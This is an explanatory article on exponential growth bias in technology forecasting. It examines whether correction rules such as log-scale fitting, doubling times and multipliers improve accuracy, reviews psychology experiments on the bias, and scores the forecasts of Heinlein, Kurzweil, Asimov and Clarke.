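# Do rules that correct for exponential growth improve technology forecasts or inflate them?

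## Correcting for exponential growth, and how to tell whether a correction helps

Technology forecasters estimate what machines will be able to do, what they will cost and how quickly they will spread. They often do this by extending a series of past figures, and some of those series have grown by a roughly constant percentage a year for decades. People who extend such a series by eye usually guess too low. This tendency, called exponential growth bias, usually comes from treating the growth as closer to a straight line than it is. Warning people about the bias does little to reduce it, according to Medical Xpress' *Grasping exponential growth* (2020), so some forecasters use rules instead. An exponential correction is any deliberate rule that raises or speeds up a forecast to offset the bias. It is still unclear whether such rules make technology forecasts more accurate or only raise them.

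### Straight lines, curves and logarithms

If a quantity stands at 1 today and is growing 10% a year, linear extrapolation adds 0.1 each year (1.1, 1.2, 1.3), while exponential extrapolation multiplies by 1.1 each year (1.1, 1.21, 1.33). The two forecasts are 1.5 and 1.6 after five years, 3.0 and 6.7 after 20, and 5 and 45 after 40. The choice of method therefore matters much more when the lead time, which is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about, is long. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) attributes the bias toward linear extrapolation to the fact that recent memory covers only a short stretch of an exponential curve, which looks nearly straight.

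Doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double, is another way to state a growth rate. It is about 7.3 years at 10% annual growth and about 14 years at 5%. Dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good approximation. Constant percentage growth means a constant doubling time, so a forecaster can count doublings instead of compounding percentages. Twenty years of 10% growth is about two and three-quarter doublings, which again gives a growth factor of 6.7.

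A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Constant percentage growth is a straight line on such a chart, and forecasters can extrapolate it by extending the line. Even people who work with these charts misread them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed a set of personal forecasts of AI test scores and found that many had underestimated the pace of progress. One reason was a failure to appreciate that, on a log curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than the 10% to 12% that people intuitively expect. Todd's forecasts improved after that, but Todd had also stopped choosing a rate midway between a recent fast trend and an older slow one, so the logarithmic correction doesn't explain all of the improvement.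 Test scores also can't exceed 100%, which limits how long a forecaster should keep doubling them.

### What counts as a correction

The simplest correction is to fit the trend on a logarithmic scale and extend the line. This is a form of trend extrapolation, which Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, describe as fitting a curve to past data and extending it forward. They note that success depends on choosing a suitable curve. A forecaster can check that choice against past data by plotting the series on both linear and logarithmic scales and seeing which plot is straighter. A series that has grown linearly will flatten over time on a log chart, so a straight line fitted to its early years on that chart will overshoot later values.

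Thinking in doubling times rests on the same assumption as the log-scale fit but is easier for people to work with. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential*, found that using doubling times reduces the bias.

Log-scale fitting and doubling times change how a forecaster reads a trend without making it faster than the data show. Both assume that past growth will continue, as does linear extrapolation, but they assume a constant percentage increase per period rather than a constant amount. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) warns that extrapolating from a trend gets harder if the forces that drove it change substantially, which applies under either assumption.

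Other corrections, such as multiplying an intuitive guess, add an assumption of their own. Kurzweil (2005), in *Kurzweil's Law*, recommended studying the last twenty years for clues to how much will change in the next ten. If a technology changes at a steady pace, the last twenty years hold twice the change of the last ten, so the rule's forecast is twice as high as it should be. If the pace doubles every decade, as Kurzweil believes, the last twenty years hold one and a half times the change of the last ten, but the next ten will bring twice the change of the last ten. The forecast is then slightly too low, even though this is the kind of technology the rule was meant for.

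A forecaster can also bring an expected date forward. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil recalls a Nobel laureate on a panel who said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years off. Kurzweil accepted this as the amount of work at today's rate of progress, but replied that with the rate doubling every decade, the work would take only 25 calendar years. Applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade gives 25 years, but a rate that climbs smoothly gives about 30. A bigger worry is that the laureate may have already allowed for faster progress, in which case Kurzweil counted the speed-up twice.

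Corrections can also move forecast dates later. Todd thinks AI company leaders have lately been a little too optimistic, and that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Todd chose that range after seeing the outcomes, so it is more a description of past errors than a tested rule.

The strongest assumption is that growth is faster than exponential, which means that the percentage growth rate rises, doubling times shorten, and the line on a log chart curves upward. Kurzweil found this pattern in the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Even when past data give some support for acceleration, extending it is riskier than extending a straight line, because small differences in how the curve bends soon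 make enormous differences in the forecast. Bess gives an extreme example in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*. If the first doubling takes 14 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the fifteenth takes a matter of hours, and the quantity doubles infinitely many times within 28 years. Kurzweil himself expects growth rates to become extraordinarily large but stay finite, which is a weaker assumption but still a strong one.

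### Forecast bias, accuracy and calibration

Whether any of these rules helps depends on what "helps" means, and there are at least three separate things to check.

Forecast bias is the average signed error, with overshoots counted as positive and undershoots as negative. It shows whether forecasts run too high or too low on average. Accuracy is how small the errors are, regardless of direction. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches outcomes. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about 90% of the 90% ranges contain the true value.

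For growing quantities, the choice of error measure can determine which forecasting method appears most accurate. Businesses mostly use the average percentage error. Tofallis (2021), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, points out that this measure systematically selects methods whose predictions are too low. A forecast of a positive quantity can't be more than 100% too low, but it can be 500% too high. Comparing linear with exponential forecasts by percentage error therefore favors the linear ones.

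Tofallis's remedy is to score each forecast by the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to outcome. With natural logarithms, a forecast of double the outcome scores +0.69 and one of half the outcome scores −0.69. A perfect forecast scores zero, and small scores are close to percentage errors, so 0.05 means roughly 5% too high.

There is a second reason to use logarithms here. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, work with epidemics, which also grow exponentially in their early phase. They show that for such a process

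log error = lead time × error in the average growth rate,

where the growth rate is the continuous kind, the yearly change in the logarithm. The log error thus measures what the forecaster was really trying to get right. Raw errors don't. Take two forecasters who look 20 years ahead and misjudge the growth rate by 0.02 a year, one too low and one too high. By the formula that Bosse and colleagues derive, the raw error of the low forecast is only two thirds as large as that of the high one, and the discount grows with lead time. When they rescored forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub in logarithms, the ranking of the models changed. Missing the start of an upswing now cost more, and missing the downturn after a peak cost less.

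A correction can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose ten guesses are each 20% too low. They are clearly biased, but their errors are small, about 0.22 in logarithms. If exponential extrapolations replace them, and five land at three times the outcome and five at a third of it, the average log error is zero. The bias is gone, but every forecast is worse. A forecaster with good central guesses may also be poorly calibrated, because the ranges are far too narrow. This matters here because Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues report in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* that people who underestimate exponential growth are also overconfident in their estimates. Doubling every figure in a forecast raises the range without correcting the overconfidence.

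### A quantity that grows 10% a year, until it doesn't

In the earlier example of a quantity that starts at 1 and grows 10% a year, the linear forecast for year 20 is 3.0 and the exponential forecast is 6.7. Here we assume that growth is 10% a year for the first ten years but can vary after that.

| Yearly growth in years 11–20 | Outcome in year 20 | Log error, linear forecast (3.0) | Log error, exponential forecast (6.7) |
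|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10.5 | −1.25 | −0.44 |
| 10% | 6.7 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 5% | 4.2 | −0.34 | +0.47 |
| 0% | 2.6 | +0.15 | +0.95 |

If growth holds up or accelerates, the exponential forecast is much more accurate. If growth halves to 5%, the outcome is 4.2 and the linear forecast is closer, with a log error of 0.34 against 0.47. The log errors are equal at about 5.6% growth, so the exponential forecast is still slightly better if growth slows from 10% to 6%. Percentage error would reverse that ranking. With 6% growth in the second decade, the outcome is 4.6, so the linear forecast is 35% too low and the exponential one 45% too high, although the linear forecast has the larger log error (0.44 against 0.37).

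When growth halves, the other corrections give widely different forecasts. Multiplying the linear forecast by one and a half gives 4.5, with an error of only 0.06. Multiplying it by two gives 6.0, which is about as far off as the uncorrected forecast. A forecaster who expected growth to accelerate to 20% in the second decade would have predicted 16, nearly four times too high. No one could have known from the first ten years of data to multiply by one and a half.

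Lead time also matters. At year 10 the exponential forecast is exactly right at 2.6, while the linear forecast is too low at 2.0. The exponential forecast stays closer through year 16, after which the linear forecast is closer. The form of the question matters too. If the question is when the quantity will reach 4.2, the linear forecast is 32 years and the exponential forecast is 15. The correct answer is 20, so the exponential forecast is clearly better on the date, even though it is worse on the level at year 20.

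Suppose each forecaster gives a 90% range from the central figure divided by 1.3 to the central figure times 1.3. The linear range is then 2.3 to 3.9 and the exponential range is 5.2 to 8.7, and both miss the actual value. A single miss proves little about whether a forecaster's 90% ranges are well calibrated, but switching from one forecast to the other would not have prevented it.

### Why showing the bias is not enough

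The linear forecaster in this example showed exponential growth bias by drawing a straight line for a quantity that was compounding at 10%. The forecaster also failed to foresee the slowdown, and the two errors partly cancelled. Correcting only the bias made the forecast for year 20 worse.

This can't happen in a typical experiment on the bias, because the experimenter sets the growth rule and the exponential answer is right by construction. Such an experiment can show that people underestimate compound growth, but it can't show whether technologies such as solar panels or computer chips will keep compounding at their old rates. The value of the correction depends on both. Correcting can still help despite the example. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) stresses that growth that must eventually flatten need not do so just when someone makes a forecast. The upper rows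 of the table show how far off a straight-line forecast is when growth continues.

The same gap exists when the evidence of bias comes from real forecasts instead of a laboratory. Muehlhauser (2016) asked whether people should adjust their views of AI to correct for patterns in earlier predictions. Others had urged Muehlhauser to correct for repeated hype, which calls for a downward correction. By contrast, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) found in August that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted in January, but it did not mechanically raise the odds of more extreme events. One reason for caution was that the milestones had to be easy to specify, and tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI.

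A sensible forecaster should already have removed any known bias, so the next revision should be as likely to go up as down. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks several forecasters' predicted dates for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what human minds can. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. A correction based on the drift seen by the end of 2025 would have moved the dates in the wrong direction, at least by the forecasters' own later judgement.

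## Experiments on how people misjudge exponential growth

In the best-known experiment on exponential growth bias, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people a pollution index that read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked for its value five years later. The figures are e^x for x from 1 to 5, rounded to whole numbers, so each is about 2.7 times the one before. The experimenters therefore took e^10, or about 22,000, as the correct answer. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave less than half that number, and two thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

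### How much of the growth people take in

A quantity growing at a rate r per year increases by a factor of (1 + r)^t over t years. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that their subjects answered roughly as if the factor were

(1 + r)^(βt),

where β is a number between 0 and 1. Someone with β = 1 has no bias. Someone with β = 0.5 treats 20 years of growth as if it were ten.

Most subjects were much further off than that. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, estimated β at about 0.20 for people who saw the series as numbers and 0.04 for people who saw it as a graph. With β = 0.20, people treat five years of growth in the pollution index as one, so they guess 148 × 2.7, or about 400. With β = 0.04, they guess about 180. Adding the last yearly increase, from 55 to 148, five more times gives 613.

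The full model has a second number, α, which multiplies the guess at every step, whatever the growth rate. It measures how willing someone is to name large numbers. It was usually 1.0 or slightly more, but small differences compound, so an α of 1.1 raises the guess of 400 to about 650. On rising series like this one, nearly everyone had a low β, and people differed mostly in α.

*Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) describes a different model of the bias, by Levy and Tasoff, in which a person's answer is a weighted average of the exponential and linear answers. For 10% annual growth over 20 years, those answers are 6.7 and 3.0 times the starting value, so equal weights give 4.9. The β model with β = 0.5 gives only 2.6, which is lower than the linear answer. Both models are meant only to predict people's answers, not to explain how people reach them, but they would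 lead to different corrections.

A falling exponential series is much easier for people to extrapolate than a rising one. An inverted version of the pollution index, for example, can run 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, and the correct figure five years later is 3. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave students falling series like this, the best quarter of the predictions matched the exponential answer, and the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. They favor the explanation that most of the drop has already happened in the numbers shown, and the remaining answers must lie between the last number and zero.

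The falling series also show that people don't just extend a straight line. The index last fell by 694, from 1,097 to 403, and another drop of that size would take it below zero. A linear forecast would therefore exaggerate the fall, but most of the students underestimated it. In technology forecasts, then, the size of the bias may depend on the choice of units. The price of a unit of computing falls while the amount of computing a dollar buys rises, and a correction that suits one series could be too strong for the other.

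Gregory Jones proposed in 1977 that people extend a polynomial, a curve built from powers of time such as t² and t³, instead of a weakened exponential. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, tested this by showing 128 psychology students the same stretch of growth as three, five or seven numbers. The simplest polynomial through seven points climbs faster than the one through three, so if Jones were right, students shown more numbers should have guessed higher, but their guesses were lower by about a factor of three. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, later defended the polynomial account with another researcher's data on inflation, so the form of the error remains in dispute.

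The students who saw fewer numbers came closer to the truth, but they were no more sensitive to growth, since their β was about zero, as in the other groups. Their estimates were larger overall, which is a difference in α. Multiplying every intuitive guess by a constant, one of the corrections described earlier, also raises α without changing β. A constant can be right for one growth rate and lead time, but it will be wrong for others.

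### How firm the evidence is

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, concludes that a seminal study of how laypeople extrapolate exponential growth is seriously flawed, even though researchers cite it more and more often. Hamann sees the case as a reminder that even experienced researchers underestimate exponential dynamics, and urges others to check old findings before repeating them.

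One weakness of the 1975 pollution question is that its five figures don't determine a sixth, let alone a tenth. Wagenaar and Timmers calculate that the simplest polynomial through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 reaches 2,625 after four more years, while the exponential reaches about 8,100. After a fifth year, the polynomial gives about 4,350. Someone who gave that answer would have fitted the data perfectly but still counted among the 90% who guessed less than half the correct value. However, two thirds of the participants gave less than 2,200, which is too low even for the polynomial. Another weakness is that the growth was extreme. The index nearly triples every year, while even the fastest stretch of Kurzweil's computing trend was a yearly doubling.

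The bias also appears in other tasks. Wagenaar and Timmers reported it again in 1979 in a task about duckweed spreading over a pond, which gave subjects no figures. It persists in household finance, where growth is slower and the rule is familiar. McKenzie and Liersch report in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011) that most participants expected retirement savings to grow linearly over 40 years.

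The best way to remove the ambiguity is to tell people the growth rate. Schonger and Sele did this in March 2020 with students at Swiss universities, excluding those in mathematics, science and engineering. One group of 116 read that 974 people had an infectious disease and that the number was growing by 9% a day. Without a calculator, they estimated how many people would have it after 30 days. The correct answer is about 13,000. The median guess was 5,000, and 65% guessed too low. At 26% a day, the correct answer is about a million, but the median guess was 15,000 and 90% guessed too low.

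The bias is real, but its size varies a great deal. With α set to 1, the median guesses in this group correspond to a β of 0.63 for the slow growth and 0.39 for the fast growth. Both are far above the 0.20 and 0.04 of the early experiments, and they differ from each other even though the same people answered both questions. These results give little support for a correction that assumes one fixed β.

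### Step-by-step prompts

In three online experiments in the United States in March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that people who worked through an epidemic's growth in steps gave average estimates 173% higher than people who made a single guess. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the test that November with 124 German political science students. All the students read that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on March 22 and about 50,000 on March 25, and estimated the figure for April 9. The experimenters' answer was 1.6 million, which is 50,000 doubled five times. Half the students also read that the easiest method was to double the number every three days, and had space to write down the totals for days 3, 6, 9 and 12. Their average estimate was 142% higher than that of the unaided half.

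Careless answers can raise the average even when understanding hasn't improved, because they can be far too high but can't fall below zero. When Jäckle and Ettensperger reexamined the American data, they found that many respondents had given unrealistically high figures at the very first step. They suspect that 10–15% had not read the question properly or had clicked at random. The student data didn't show this pattern, so the benefit of the prompts is probably real, but the 173% is a poor measure of its size.

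The prompts also supplied the doubling time and the method of calculation, rather than just encouraging people to give higher estimates, so only some arithmetic was left. A technology forecaster can work in steps too, but has to find the doubling time first.

### Doubling times and dates

A second group in Schonger and Sele's experiment (111 students) got the same two questions with doubling times instead of percentages. The doubling time was eight days for slow growth and three days for fast growth. The median guess for slow growth rose from 5,000 to 15,000, slightly above the true figure of about 13,000. For fast growth it rose from 15,000 to 256,000, still only about a quarter of the true figure.

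The slight overshoot probably comes from rounding. Thirty days contain three and three-quarter eight-day doublings, and someone who rounds this to four gets 974 × 16, or about 15,600. The fast growth involves exactly ten doublings, which need no rounding but are hard to keep track of in one's head. No single multiplier could correct both medians, because the median for slow growth would need to come down by about an eighth and the median for fast growth would need to be nearly four times as high.

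Schonger and Sele's 2020 paper also reports answers to a different kind of question. Two more groups, of 116 students each, estimated how long it would take to reach a million infections. The table shows the median answers from all four groups. The brackets give the β that each median implies if α is 1.

| Question | Correct answer | Median with growth rates | Median with doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
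| Slow growth, cases after 30 days | about 13,000 | 5,000 (β = 0.63) | 15,000 (β = 1.05) |
| Fast growth, cases after 30 days | about 1 million | 15,000 (β = 0.39) | 256,000 (β = 0.80) |
| Slow growth, days to 1 million | 80 | 90 (β = 0.89) | 80 (β = 1.00) |
| Fast growth, days to 1 million | 30 | 30 (β = 1.00) | 30 (β = 1.00) |

When participants were asked for a date, the typical answer was right or nearly right even without doubling times, but individual answers varied. Among participants given growth rates, 42% overestimated how long fast growth would take to reach a million, and 54% did so for slow growth. With doubling times, the shares fell to 21% and 28%. Timmers and Wagenaar had found something similar decades earlier. Students who estimated when a falling series would reach a given level did better than the fitted model predicted, and even the weaker ones were at most two years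 late on a five-year forecast.

Technology forecasts often give a date, such as the year when solar power will reach a certain price. If people's intuition is already close to right for such questions, a correction that brings every date forward will make good answers too early. But these students were given the growth rate, and someone who has to work it out from a chart or a column of figures may do worse.

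### Logarithmic charts

Hutzler and colleagues tested whether charts help people predict exponential growth. In April 2020 they showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of five imaginary epidemics and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. Some charts had a linear vertical axis and others a logarithmic one. The axis ended either at 1,000, which suited the data, or at 10,000, as it might if the chart also had to fit a larger outbreak elsewhere.

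People guessed lowest on the linear charts whose axis ran to 10,000, where the early growth looks almost flat. On logarithmic charts, their guesses were close to correct for the slowest epidemic, which grew by an average of 31% a day, and at 34% they were still more accurate than on linear charts. At 36% to 38%, people underestimated the growth on every kind of chart, and logarithmic charts were little or no better than a linear chart with a suitable axis.

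The good result at 31% is weaker support for logarithmic charts than it seems, because the epidemics were slowing down. Each began with a doubling on the first day, and by day 30 the slowest was growing by only 22% a day. Its line on a logarithmic chart flattened, so anyone who extended the early slope would have overshot. Hutzler and colleagues note that the slowdown makes the task easier for people who extrapolate with too small an exponent. As in the earlier example of a quantity whose growth halves, a bias toward low guesses and a failure to allow for the slowdown could partly cancel out, so an accurate average doesn't show that people read the chart correctly. The researchers also dropped 49 unusually high answers out of about 2,400, which is reasonable but lowers the averages a little.

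According to the editorial *Highlights in psychology*, Melnik-Leroy and colleagues found that people made more errors describing a graph when its scale was logarithmic, but that linear scales misled them when they had to predict the course of exponential growth. A short lesson reduced both problems.

### Confidence in one's own answer

Schonger and Sele asked the Swiss students how others had done on the fast-growth question. In the group given growth rates, 83% said that most people had guessed too low, as did 91% of the group given doubling times. Most students in both groups had guessed too low themselves, so knowing about the bias did not prevent it. In their 2020 paper, Schonger and Sele cite some studies in which lessons partly reduced the bias and others in which lessons had almost no effect.

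Levy and Tasoff (2017) found in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* that people are also overconfident in answers they work out with a spreadsheet. Someone who trusts a spreadsheet too much can make a mistake in the formula and accept the result. Cordes and colleagues also found overconfidence. Jäckle and Ettensperger, who cite both studies, add that people blame their difficulties on poor mental arithmetic when the real problem is that they don't understand exponential growth.

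The same students in Switzerland were even worse at judging what a change in the growth rate does. Slowing the epidemic from 26% to 9% a day would prevent about 986,000 infections in 30 days. The median guess was 8,600 when growth was stated as a rate and 82,000 when it was stated as a doubling time. Most students did not subtract one of their own estimates from the other, and their guesses were usually smaller than that difference. This is worrying because a forecaster who is unsure whether a technology will grow quickly or slowly needs a range that covers both outcomes, and people seem to underestimate how far apart those outcomes are.

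In all the experiments on prompts, charts and doubling times described here, participants gave single numbers rather than ranges. The results therefore show whether a correction moves the typical answer closer to the truth, but they can't show whether it improves calibration.

### Correcting people who need different corrections

Suppose a quantity will grow 100-fold. Someone with β = 0.2 expects it to grow by a factor of 100^0.2, or about 2.5. If we know this person's β, we can recover the correct factor of 100 by raising the guess to the power of 1/0.2, or 5.

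The same rule overcorrects for someone with β = 0.8. This person expects about 40-fold growth, which is too low by a factor of 2.5. Raising 40 to the fifth power gives about 100 million, which is too high by a factor of a million. For someone with no bias, the rule would give 10 billion.

It is easy to work out who gains from such a rule. If G is the true growth factor and the rule raises every guess to the power k, then

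log error after correction = (βk − 1) × ln G.

If true growth is G-fold and a person guesses G^β, the log error before correction is (β − 1) × ln G. Raising the guess to a power k above 1 makes the error smaller only if β is below 2/(k + 1), which is one third for the fifth-power rule. When true growth is 100-fold, a person exactly at that threshold guesses about 4.6, and the rule turns this into roughly 2,150. Both figures are off by a factor of about 22, the guess too low and the corrected figure too high.

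Choosing k to suit the average person doesn't solve the problem. If half of a group has β = 0.2 and half has β = 0.8, the average β is 0.5, so the natural correction is to square every guess. The guesses of 2.5 become 6.3, and the guesses of 40 become about 1,600. Every answer is then off by a factor of 16, half too low and half too high. Squaring eliminates the forecast bias, measured in logarithms, but makes the forecasts less accurate, because the average size of the log error rises from 2.3 to 2.8.

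Timmers and Wagenaar found differences this large. On falling series that started near 25,000, β was 0.89 at the better quartile of their subjects and 0.22 at the worse one. Differences this large can also occur when one person answers two different questions. For the Swiss students who were given growth rates, raising the growth factor in each guess to the power of about 2.5 would turn the median for fast growth into the correct answer of one million. The same rule would turn their median for slow growth from 5,000 into about 62,000, nearly five times the correct answer.

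Technology forecasters probably differ from one another even more than the students in a single experiment do. Some guess by eye, while others fit a line on a logarithmic chart, which already accounts for compounding. Raising all their forecasts by the same rule makes the chart users' forecasts too high, and it helps those who guess by eye only if the rule is about the right strength. Giving people a doubling time and letting them calculate is safer because it has less effect on the answers of those who would have been right anyway.

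### Growth that the experimenter guarantees

Schonger and Sele divide the task into two steps. A person must first recognize that a process is exponential, and then override an intuitive estimate that is probably too low. They recommend teaching students to choose among several kinds of curve, including linear, exponential and logistic (the standard S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling). Most of these experiments test only the second step, because the question already establishes that the growth is exponential.

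Wagenaar and Timmers asked what value a series would reach "provided that the process goes on uninhibited", and Timmers and Wagenaar told their subjects to assume that nothing would stop the trend. Low answers therefore can't be explained as predictions that growth would slow. People forecasting a real technology aren't given that assumption, so a low forecast may combine an error in compounding with an expectation, possibly a sound one, that the trend will weaken. A correction that treats the whole gap between the forecast and the exponential trend as bias removes the expectation along with the error.

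Jäckle and Ettensperger's question was about a real epidemic. If infections had kept doubling every three days, the United States would have had 1.6 million by April 9, 2020. It had fewer than half a million confirmed infections on that date, because the doubling time had lengthened. A participant who guessed 600,000 would have shown exponential growth bias by the experiment's standard, even though the guess was above the confirmed count.

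## Heinlein and Kurzweil: futurists who assumed acceleration

Outside the laboratory, nobody can guarantee that growth will continue. The futurists Robert Heinlein, a science fiction writer, and Kurzweil assumed that it would continue and even speed up. They turned this assumption into a forecasting rule and made many forecasts that other people later checked. Heinlein described life in the year 2000 half a century in advance, and Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019 and later years.

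### Heinlein's steepest line

Heinlein wrote the essay *Where To?* in 1949 and 1950 for Cosmopolitan, which rejected it, according to the Heinlein Archive. Galaxy Science Fiction published it in 1952. The essay includes a graph of what Heinlein called the curve of human achievement, which stood for many things, such as power use, the speed of transport, the number of scientists and the growth of knowledge. Heinlein drew four ways to extend the curve. The most cautious slows down at once, the second reaches a point of diminishing returns, the third continues at the present rate as a tangent to the curve (a linear extrapolation), and the fourth rises "with increasing steepness". Heinlein called the fourth correct and thought that only "very daring minds" would go even as far as the third.

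Heinlein also put a number on the rule, telling readers they could count on at least eight times as much change in the next fifty years as in the past fifty. When a quantity grows exponentially, its change over the next fifty years equals its change over the last fifty multiplied by its fifty-year growth factor. A factor of eight means three doublings in fifty years, or about 4.2% growth a year, which is fairly slow. A linear forecast along the tangent to this curve would predict about 2.4 times as much change as in the past fifty years, so the correction raises the predicted change by a factor of 3.4.

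Nobody can check the number, because human achievement has no unit. Heinlein relied on axioms instead of arithmetic to get from the curve to particular forecasts. One was that common-sense predictions are always too timid, and another was that the more extravagant a prediction sounds, the more likely it is to come true. This goes well beyond correcting for exponential growth bias, because it sets no limit on how far a forecaster should raise a prediction.

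The essay lists 19 forecasts. Heinlein expected that by 2000 people would have explored the solar system and started building a ship to reach the nearest star. Medicine would have conquered cancer, the common cold and tooth decay. Travel at a thousand miles an hour would be commonplace, but airliners in 2000 flew at less than 600. He also correctly predicted a personal telephone small enough to carry in a handbag.

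Platt (1965) argued against this way of thinking. Many measures of technical achievement had been growing exponentially, like the number of bacteria in a colony, but no such growth can continue forever, and a colony's growth slows as it starts to exhaust its nutrients. This is true, but a forecaster can't tell from it which curves will flatten before 2000.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

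Kurzweil offered data and a mechanism. He contrasted the "intuitive linear" view, which projects today's rate of progress forward, with the "historical exponential" view, in which the rate keeps rising. He expected the twenty-first century to see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. That figure uses the same shortcut as his 25-year estimate for nanotechnology. If the rate doubles smoothly every decade, the total is about 15,000 years.

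The mechanism, which Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, is feedback. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, so better computers lead to faster improvement. In Kurzweil's model, computing power per dollar is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Knowledge in turn grows in proportion to computing power, so

yearly increase in W = k × W,

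where k is a constant. This is ordinary exponential growth. But spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially, and more spending means more computation, so Kurzweil changes the equation to

yearly increase in W = k × N × W.

The growth rate is now k × N, which rises with spending, so growth is faster than exponential. (The formula that Kurzweil derives from this is slightly wrong, since its growth rate rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. The curve he fits to the data doesn't have this problem.)

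The model assumes that each extra calculation adds as much to knowledge as earlier ones did. If discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, k falls, and rising spending may only keep growth steady. The AI 2027 scenario relies on the same kind of feedback, with AI systems speeding up AI research.

Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. He thinks a new technology takes over each time an old one reaches its limits, as happened when computing moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. But four transitions in a single field are too few to show that a successor will always arrive in time.

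On Kurzweil's fitted curve, computing power per dollar doubles every 4.1 years in 1900 and every 1.2 years in 2000. He estimated that a human brain performs 20,000 trillion calculations a second. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing power in about 2023 and as much as all human brains together in about 2049. If the doubling time had stayed at 1.2 years after 2000, the dates would be about 2028 and 2068, so assuming further acceleration moves the first date forward by about 5 years and the second by about 19.

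Kurzweil's best example of a successful forecast that assumed exponential growth is the Human Genome Project. When it began, critics pointed out that sequencing the genome would take thousands of years at the speed of the time. The project was scheduled to take fifteen years and finished slightly early.

### Heinlein, Asimov and Clarke

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky examined whether thoughtful people are hopeless at predicting the distant future. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by Heinlein and two other science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. All three were famous for their stories rather than their accuracy, so choosing them avoids the usual problem of picking forecasters by their successes.

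Arb collected about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, ignored their fiction, and hired people to grade the predictions. The graders also rated how far each prediction departed from the conventional wisdom of its time. The table shows the share of predictions with a lead time of at least 30 years that came true, leaving out ambiguous cases. Karnofsky gives the figures for all predictions, those about technical capability, and difficult ones. The other two rows are calculated from his figures by subtraction.

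| Predictions that came true | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23 of 52 (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| Difficult | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Less difficult | 13 of 31 (42%) | 115 of 253 (45%) | 18 of 43 (42%) |
| What technology could do | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Its interaction with the economy or culture | 12 of 37 (32%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

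Karnofsky finds Asimov quite impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein unserious. He thinks many of Heinlein's hits were obvious, such as the prediction that nobody would travel through time. Leech (2022) sums up the three writers as not great but not terrible in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*.

Heinlein did about as well as the others on the less difficult predictions. His whole shortfall comes from the difficult ones, of which only one in 17 came true. This contradicts the axiom that extravagant predictions are more likely to come true. The graders knew the outcomes, and a failed prediction can look more extravagant in hindsight. Even so, Asimov and Clarke scored higher on difficult predictions than on the rest.

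Some of the best predictions were restrained. In 1964, Asimov wrote that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. Karnofsky notes that many of Clarke's correct predictions also amount to saying that progress won't be too exciting, and he finds them less impressive for that reason. Such predictions are still useful for testing exponential corrections, because someone who extrapolated from the fast progress of early spaceflight would have been wrong.

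The grading is open to dispute. Heinlein wrote that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty years. Although he made this prediction years before the first satellite, a grader took it to mean mass travel and marked it wrong. The passage is about hospitals for old people on the Moon, which gives some support to the grader's reading. Arb also marked as correct a prediction that a giant radar net and an electronic brain would control all aircraft, even though Heinlein was still saying in 1980 that someone ought to build such a system. *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions* regrades all 20 predictions on another critic's list because its author disagrees with the critic's judgments.

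Most of the predictions also had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average lead time of the same writer's dated predictions. The strictest group, difficult predictions of technical capability with a definite date, contains only six resolved cases for Asimov, 11 for Clarke and one for Heinlein.

### Kurzweil's scores, from 86% to 7%

Kurzweil counted 127 of his 147 predictions as correct, or 86%, a much higher share than anyone else has found. His count includes 12 that he called essentially correct because they were off by only a year or two.

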